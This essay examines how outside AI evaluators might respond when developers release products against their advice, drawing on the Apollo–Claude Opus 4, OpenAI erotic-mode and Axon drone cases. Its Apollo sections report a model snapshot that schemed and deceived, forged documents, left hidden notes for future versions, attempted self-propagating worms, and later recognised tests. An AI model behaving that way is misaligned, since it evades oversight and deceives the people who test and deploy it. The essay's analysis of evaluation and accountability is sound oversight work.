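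Unlike a trial's monitoring board, which knows more than the sponsor, an evaluator will rarely know more than the developer. This slightly reduces the evaluator's responsibility for what the developer does, because the developer has usually seen the evidence of danger, whereas a sponsor may not learn of it if the board keeps quiet. It doesn't reduce the evaluator's responsibility to the hospital, which has seen none of the evidence. After a release, an evaluator could act more like a monitor if its contract let it inspect reports of misuse every month and recommend switching off a feature when the reports passed an agreed number.

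An evaluator's contract with a developer cannot create a regulator. The FDA could make Orexigen run another trial because the company needed the agency's approval to keep selling the drug. Few public authorities have comparable power over an AI release, and an evaluator's warning may achieve nothing if the authority that receives it has no duty to respond.

### Consent and recall

People who join a drug trial agree to take an experimental drug after hearing about its risks, and they can leave. The patients in the hospital case never agreed to rely on the model and could not have withdrawn from its effects. The FDA requires a monitoring board for only one kind of trial, the kind in which patients cannot consent, and supporters of compulsory outside testing could cite that rule. Nobody asks bystanders to consent to new cars or software either, as a developer might point out, but that is partly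 why governments set safety standards for cars.

Monitors can also wait for more evidence, because they will get another chance to stop the trial. The VIGOR board could vote to continue in November and meet again in December. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can similarly withdraw it or restrict what it does, although this will not undo an attack that has already happened. But nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, once the public has downloaded them. An evaluator testing a downloadable model has only one chance to review it, before the release, so it should recommend a delay on weaker evidence of severe harm than it would need if the developer could still switch the model off.

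## What to do when the developer releases anyway

A developer can read a recommendation to delay, disagree with it and release the model. Three fairly well-documented cases show what may happen when outsiders object to an AI company's plans. In one, Apollo Research objected as an evaluator, after testing a model. In the other two, advisers to OpenAI and to Axon, which makes police equipment, objected to planned products they had not tested.

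### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the released model reproduces Apollo's summary. The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later versions of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy it, publicly or internally.

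Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and attributed most of it to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing text that a business gives a model before users arrive. Staff then discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. They restored it and made several other changes to the training. Early snapshots had almost always agreed to help sell sham medical products, but the final model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models. Anthropic released the final model with stricter safeguards than it had used before, but it adopted them as a precaution against help with weapons, chiefly biological ones, and not because of Apollo's findings.

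Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had objected to, but it released the final version without any results from Apollo's tests on it. Anthropic admitted this and said it believed, based on its own similar scenarios, that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use.

Apollo Research tested the final version after the release. Its *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that, when given an ordinary goal or none, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, though still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When the instructions told the model that nothing but its goal mattered, Apollo found no significant change. Anthropic's belief was therefore only partly right, and customers who read the system card in May could not have known which part was right.

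Apollo also doubted its own advice. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards Anthropic planned to add, and it had trouble predicting real behaviour from its artificial scenarios. It now describes the advice as a "soft recommendation" not to deploy the snapshot before further investigation and safety training, and has drafted a clearer version that asks for both. The new wording is much better because outsiders can check whether a developer has met a condition. If an evaluator only says "don't deploy" and the developer then changes the model, people can disagree about whether the developer took the advice.

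According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, Apollo did not give the company the full details of its tests. Keeping tests secret stops a developer from training a model to pass them, but then only the evaluator can repeat them. An evaluator that keeps its tests secret should get a promise of access to the final version of the model before testing starts.

### The objection to ChatGPT's erotic mode

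In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on how its products affect people's mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) included the sentence "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults.

The council unanimously opposed OpenAI's planned erotic mode when the company briefed it in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. Members thought users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors would get past the age checks. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead. Its age-detection system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults,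 which could have given access to 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who used the chatbot each week.

OpenAI postponed the launch in early March. By the end of the month it had shelved the mode indefinitely, saying it wanted to do long-term research first (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026). The council probably doesn't deserve all the credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes engineers who could not reliably filter out illegal scenarios, employees who thought the product was beneath the company's mission, and investors who saw a large risk for a small profit. It suggests that the investors may have been decisive. The mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper.

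OpenAI's sentence about responsibility is useful because it makes it harder for the company to blame its advisers. If OpenAI had launched the mode, the advisers would still have been responsible for their own warning and for whether they let the company keep using their names.

### The Axon resignations

Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. In May 2022 its AI ethics board, made up of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers, voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced a much larger plan to station such drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras that streamed live video. The board had never considered this use, though Axon had promised to consult it.

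Nine of the 12 members resigned four days later, including Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine had not. In *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role to be advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They seem to have left because Axon had bypassed them and ignored years of warnings about surveillance, not simply because it had overruled them.

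Axon paused the programme, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. In September 2022 the company created a new advisory council, led by one of its own executives. A year later Axon was still exploring armed drones and had bought a company that makes drones for the military, though it had no armed drone for sale.

In all three cases the company changed course to some extent, but other people had pushed in the same direction. Anthropic's staff already knew about the behaviour, OpenAI's investors disliked the erotic mode, and Axon's announcement alarmed the public. Outside objections may work best when they support people inside the company who already have doubts, which is a good reason to raise objections early, while those people can still use them.

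### Seven ways to respond

When a developer rejects an evaluator's advice, the evaluator has seven main options, ranging from writing a private memo to reporting to a regulator. The more drastic the option, the more access the evaluator usually loses, and the law offers little protection for any of the seven.

| Response | Likely cost in future access | Legal protection in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record its dissent privately | Very little | It rarely needs any, because the developer already has the findings |
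| Demand a written response | Little | Only what the contract promises |
| Correct a misleading citation | Moderate, because it embarrasses the developer | A right to correct, if the contract includes one |
| Publish the findings | Low with the developer's permission and high without it | Little against a claim that it broke the contract |
| Refuse further work | It gives up one developer's models, perhaps for a while | It may decline new contracts freely |
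| Resign before the work is finished | High, and other developers may become wary | Whatever the contract allows it to do and say |
| Report to a regulator | High, if the developer finds out | None for evaluators under California's SB 53, and more in the European Union |

#### Recorded dissent

A useful dissent records the evidence, the recommendation, who received it and when, and what would change the evaluator's mind. The evaluator should send it to someone with the authority to delay the release. It will rarely reverse a decision, but it may reach an executive who had heard only a favorable summary. After an accident, it lets investigators see who knew what.

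Dissent helps an evaluator most on Kutz's account of complicity, because it is good evidence that the evaluator did not intend to contribute to the release. It helps less on Lepora and Goodin's account, because it does not reduce the evaluator's contribution.

#### A written response

The evaluator can ask the developer to state in writing, before the release, which findings it disputes, what it has changed and who accepts the remaining risk. In the hospital case, the most important question would have been whether anyone had tested methods similar to the one the evaluator reported. If the answer is no, an executive who has to sign it might delay the release by a week.

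Anthropic's reply to Apollo is a good model in most ways. The company published Apollo's advice, agreed that the rise in scheming was "highly concerning", explained what it had changed and admitted what it had not tested. But it published this reply with the release, too late for Apollo to use it to ask for another test.

A good answer from the developer may show that the evaluator was wrong. Apollo, for example, did not know about the safeguards that Anthropic planned. If the answer is evasive, the evaluator will find it much harder to claim later that it thought the release was reasonable. Asking can therefore increase the evaluator's share of the blame if it then does nothing, but that is not a good reason to avoid asking.

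#### Correcting a misleading citation

On February 27, 2026, about a month after the council reportedly opposed the erotic mode, OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was working closely with the council's experts. The statement was about a different feature, which would let adults name a trusted contact, and it was presumably true. But readers could not have told from it that the same experts objected to the company's planned erotic mode.

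An evaluator in this position can often correct the record in two sentences, such as "We tested version 3.1 and recommended a delay. We have not tested version 3.2." Of the seven responses, this one probably does the most good for the effort it takes, because it reaches the people who would otherwise rely on the evaluator's name. It also reduces the evaluator's blame on Gardner's account and on Lepora and Goodin's, since the evaluator contributes less to a harmful release if fewer people trust the model because of the evaluator's work.

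An evaluator can cite SB 53 when arguing with the developer's lawyers. The law forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. However, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A statement that mentions outside testing but omits the testers' advice may well be misleading without breaking this law.

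#### Publication

Anthropic published Apollo's advice, and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) brought it to many people who would not have read a system card of more than 100 pages. Apollo then published its own comparison of the two versions, with Anthropic's permission. This seems to have done Apollo little harm, since it had access to another unreleased Claude model the following winter. But Anthropic agreed with Apollo's findings, and a developer that thought a report was wrong might be less forgiving.

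Axon's former board members published their reasons in January 2023, seven months after they left. A summary from the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, lists safeguards that the board had worked out. These included a ban on drones firing their weapons autonomously and a requirement that police get approval from legislators first. City councils could use these proposals even if Axon ignored them, and would have learned much less from a resignation letter alone.

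Publishing without permission is much harder to justify when the evaluator has promised confidentiality. If evaluators broke such promises whenever they disagreed with a developer, developers would stop showing them anything important. An evaluator might still be right to break its promise if people faced serious harm soon, a warning would help them protect themselves, and the developer and the authorities had refused to act. The warning should leave out details that would help an attacker. The evaluator may still lose a lawsuit, but on every account of complicity it could strongly rebut the charge that it helped the developer.

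#### Refusal and resignation

Refusing further work means turning down the next contract, while resigning means leaving an engagement before it is finished. Neither affects the developer much unless people notice. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, explains that the model recognised tests too often for the results to mean much, and complains that this was presented as a procedural footnote instead of an alarm. Apollo was not protesting, but if readers overlook a refusal that the developer discloses, they will certainly overlook one that nobody mentions.

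Resigning has larger drawbacks. The Axon board members gave up what they called an unparalleled view of what police technology makers were considering producing, and Axon replaced them with a group it could control more easily. An evaluator that quits halfway through also leaves tests undone and may miss a flaw that would have convinced the developer to wait.

Both responses stop an evaluator from contributing to the developer's later wrongs, but neither undoes its earlier contributions. The evaluator should therefore withdraw permission to use its name at the same time. On Gardner's account, leaving may need a justification too, if the evaluator could have prevented the next bad release by staying.

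#### Reporting to a regulator

SB 53 protects a developer's own staff much better than it protects outside evaluators. It prohibits retaliation against "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law also forbids contracts that prevent them from reporting (text on FindLaw). Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that evaluation providers have no protection from retaliation, whether they report a danger or help with a government investigation.

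If an employee of the developer and an outside evaluator both report the same dangerous flaw, the law forbids the developer to punish the employee but allows it to cancel the evaluator's contract. There is no good reason for this difference. Developers hire outside evaluators partly because employees may be afraid to deliver bad news, yet evaluators who deliver it have less legal protection.

SB 53 might not protect even the employee in the hospital case. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. LawAI points out that this definition excludes cyberattacks directed by a person, however large. An employee who reported the weakness would instead need to show reasonable cause to believe that the developer had broken the law, perhaps by publishing a misleading statement. Tech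 Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* predicts that the law's many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, while a company must have more than $500 million in revenue to count as a large developer.

Other places offer more protection. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of dangers that break no law. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and can also protect the organisations that employ them. The AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the AI Act itself. A report made in the EU may also achieve more, because the Commission can restrict a model, whereas LawAI finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless somebody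 has broken the law.

Reporting is the closest an evaluator can come to a veto, because it puts the evidence in front of someone who may have one. On Gardner's account, failing to prevent a wrong can count as complicity, so silence is very hard to excuse when an evaluator knows of a grave danger and has permission to report it. The lack of legal protection only partly excuses silence, because losing a contract is much less serious than the threat that excuses Lepora and Goodin's bank teller.

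### Why a threat to leave can do more than leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving it (exit) or by complaining and trying to change it (voice). He thought that if leaving is easy, people may go before they have tried to improve anything, but if they can't leave at all, nobody has much reason to listen to them.

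Suppose that a two-week delay would cost a developer $5 million, and that an evaluator's public departure would cost it $20 million in lost contracts. If the developer is certain that the evaluator will leave unless it delays, it will choose the delay and save $15 million. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance, it expects to lose $2 million by going ahead, so it will ignore the threat. In general, the threat works if

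chance of leaving × cost of the departure > cost of the delay

Here the chance has to be above 25%. Threatening to leave could have persuaded the developer to delay, but leaving will not, because by then the developer has already lost the $20 million and can't get it back by delaying unless the evaluator offers to return.

An evaluator can make its threat to leave more believable by writing down in advance what would make it leave and having enough other income to survive if it does. It can give the developer more to lose from its departure by securing the right to announce it and agreeing with other evaluators that they will not quietly take its place.

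An evaluator that threatens to leave over every disagreement will soon have to leave or lose its credibility. It should also bargain only with its participation, never with its findings. If it offers a more favorable report in exchange for a delay, readers will unknowingly rely on a distorted account of what it found.

Barry Friedman, who chaired Axon's board, told The Markup that he had begged the chief executive not to announce the plan without consulting the board. Axon paused its programme after the resignations, so it apparently found them damaging. It might have paused sooner if it had known before the announcement that nine people would resign, though a chief executive so attached to the plan may not have believed the warning.

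Leaving can still be worthwhile when the developer can no longer be persuaded. It frees the evaluator's staff to do something else, warns customers, and makes the next evaluator's threat to leave more credible.

### Staying to limit the harm

Until 2022, the Axon board had a good argument for staying. Axon had rejected some of its advice, but the board had influenced other decisions, such as keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and withdrawing a tool that collected data from social media. When the board voted against the drone trial, it also specified the controls Axon would need if the company went ahead anyway. If the members had resigned the first time Axon overruled them, they would probably have achieved less.

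AI evaluators have a reasonably strong argument for continuing to work with a developer that releases anyway. The next model will probably be more capable, so keeping a working relationship may matter more than protesting this release. An evaluator that stays can also test the developer's fixes, watch for misuse and press for better terms.

But anyone can make this argument, however badly things are going. Hirschman, drawing on an essay by the former official James Thomson, described officials in President Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters. This let everyone feel that the other side had been heard, and the dissenters' objections were easy to discount because they were predictable. By accepting this role, the dissenters gave up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign. As the policy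 became more dangerous, each of them thought it more important to stay.

An evaluator that objects to every release and always comes back could end up in the same role. Some signs that limiting harm has become an excuse are:

- It cannot name a decision that it changed in the past year.
- It never set a limit beyond which it would leave, or it has moved the limit each time the developer crossed it.
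- Its case for staying gets stronger whenever the developer behaves worse, so nothing the developer did could ever count as a reason to go.
- The developer mentions the evaluator in public more often than it consults it.
- It leaves things out of its reports in order to be invited back. At that point it is adding to the harm it stayed to limit.
- It would tell another evaluator in the same position to leave.

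The evaluator's own staff may not notice these signs, so every six months it could ask its board, or an outsider with no stake in the contract, to review the decision to stay. The reviewer would assume that the evaluator should leave unless the staff can show what staying has achieved.

In the hospital case, the evaluator should probably stay at first, but it should ask for a second round of testing by a fixed date and correct the system card the day the card is published. If the developer refuses to retest and keeps citing the first round, staying no longer limits much harm, and the evaluator should leave and tell people why.
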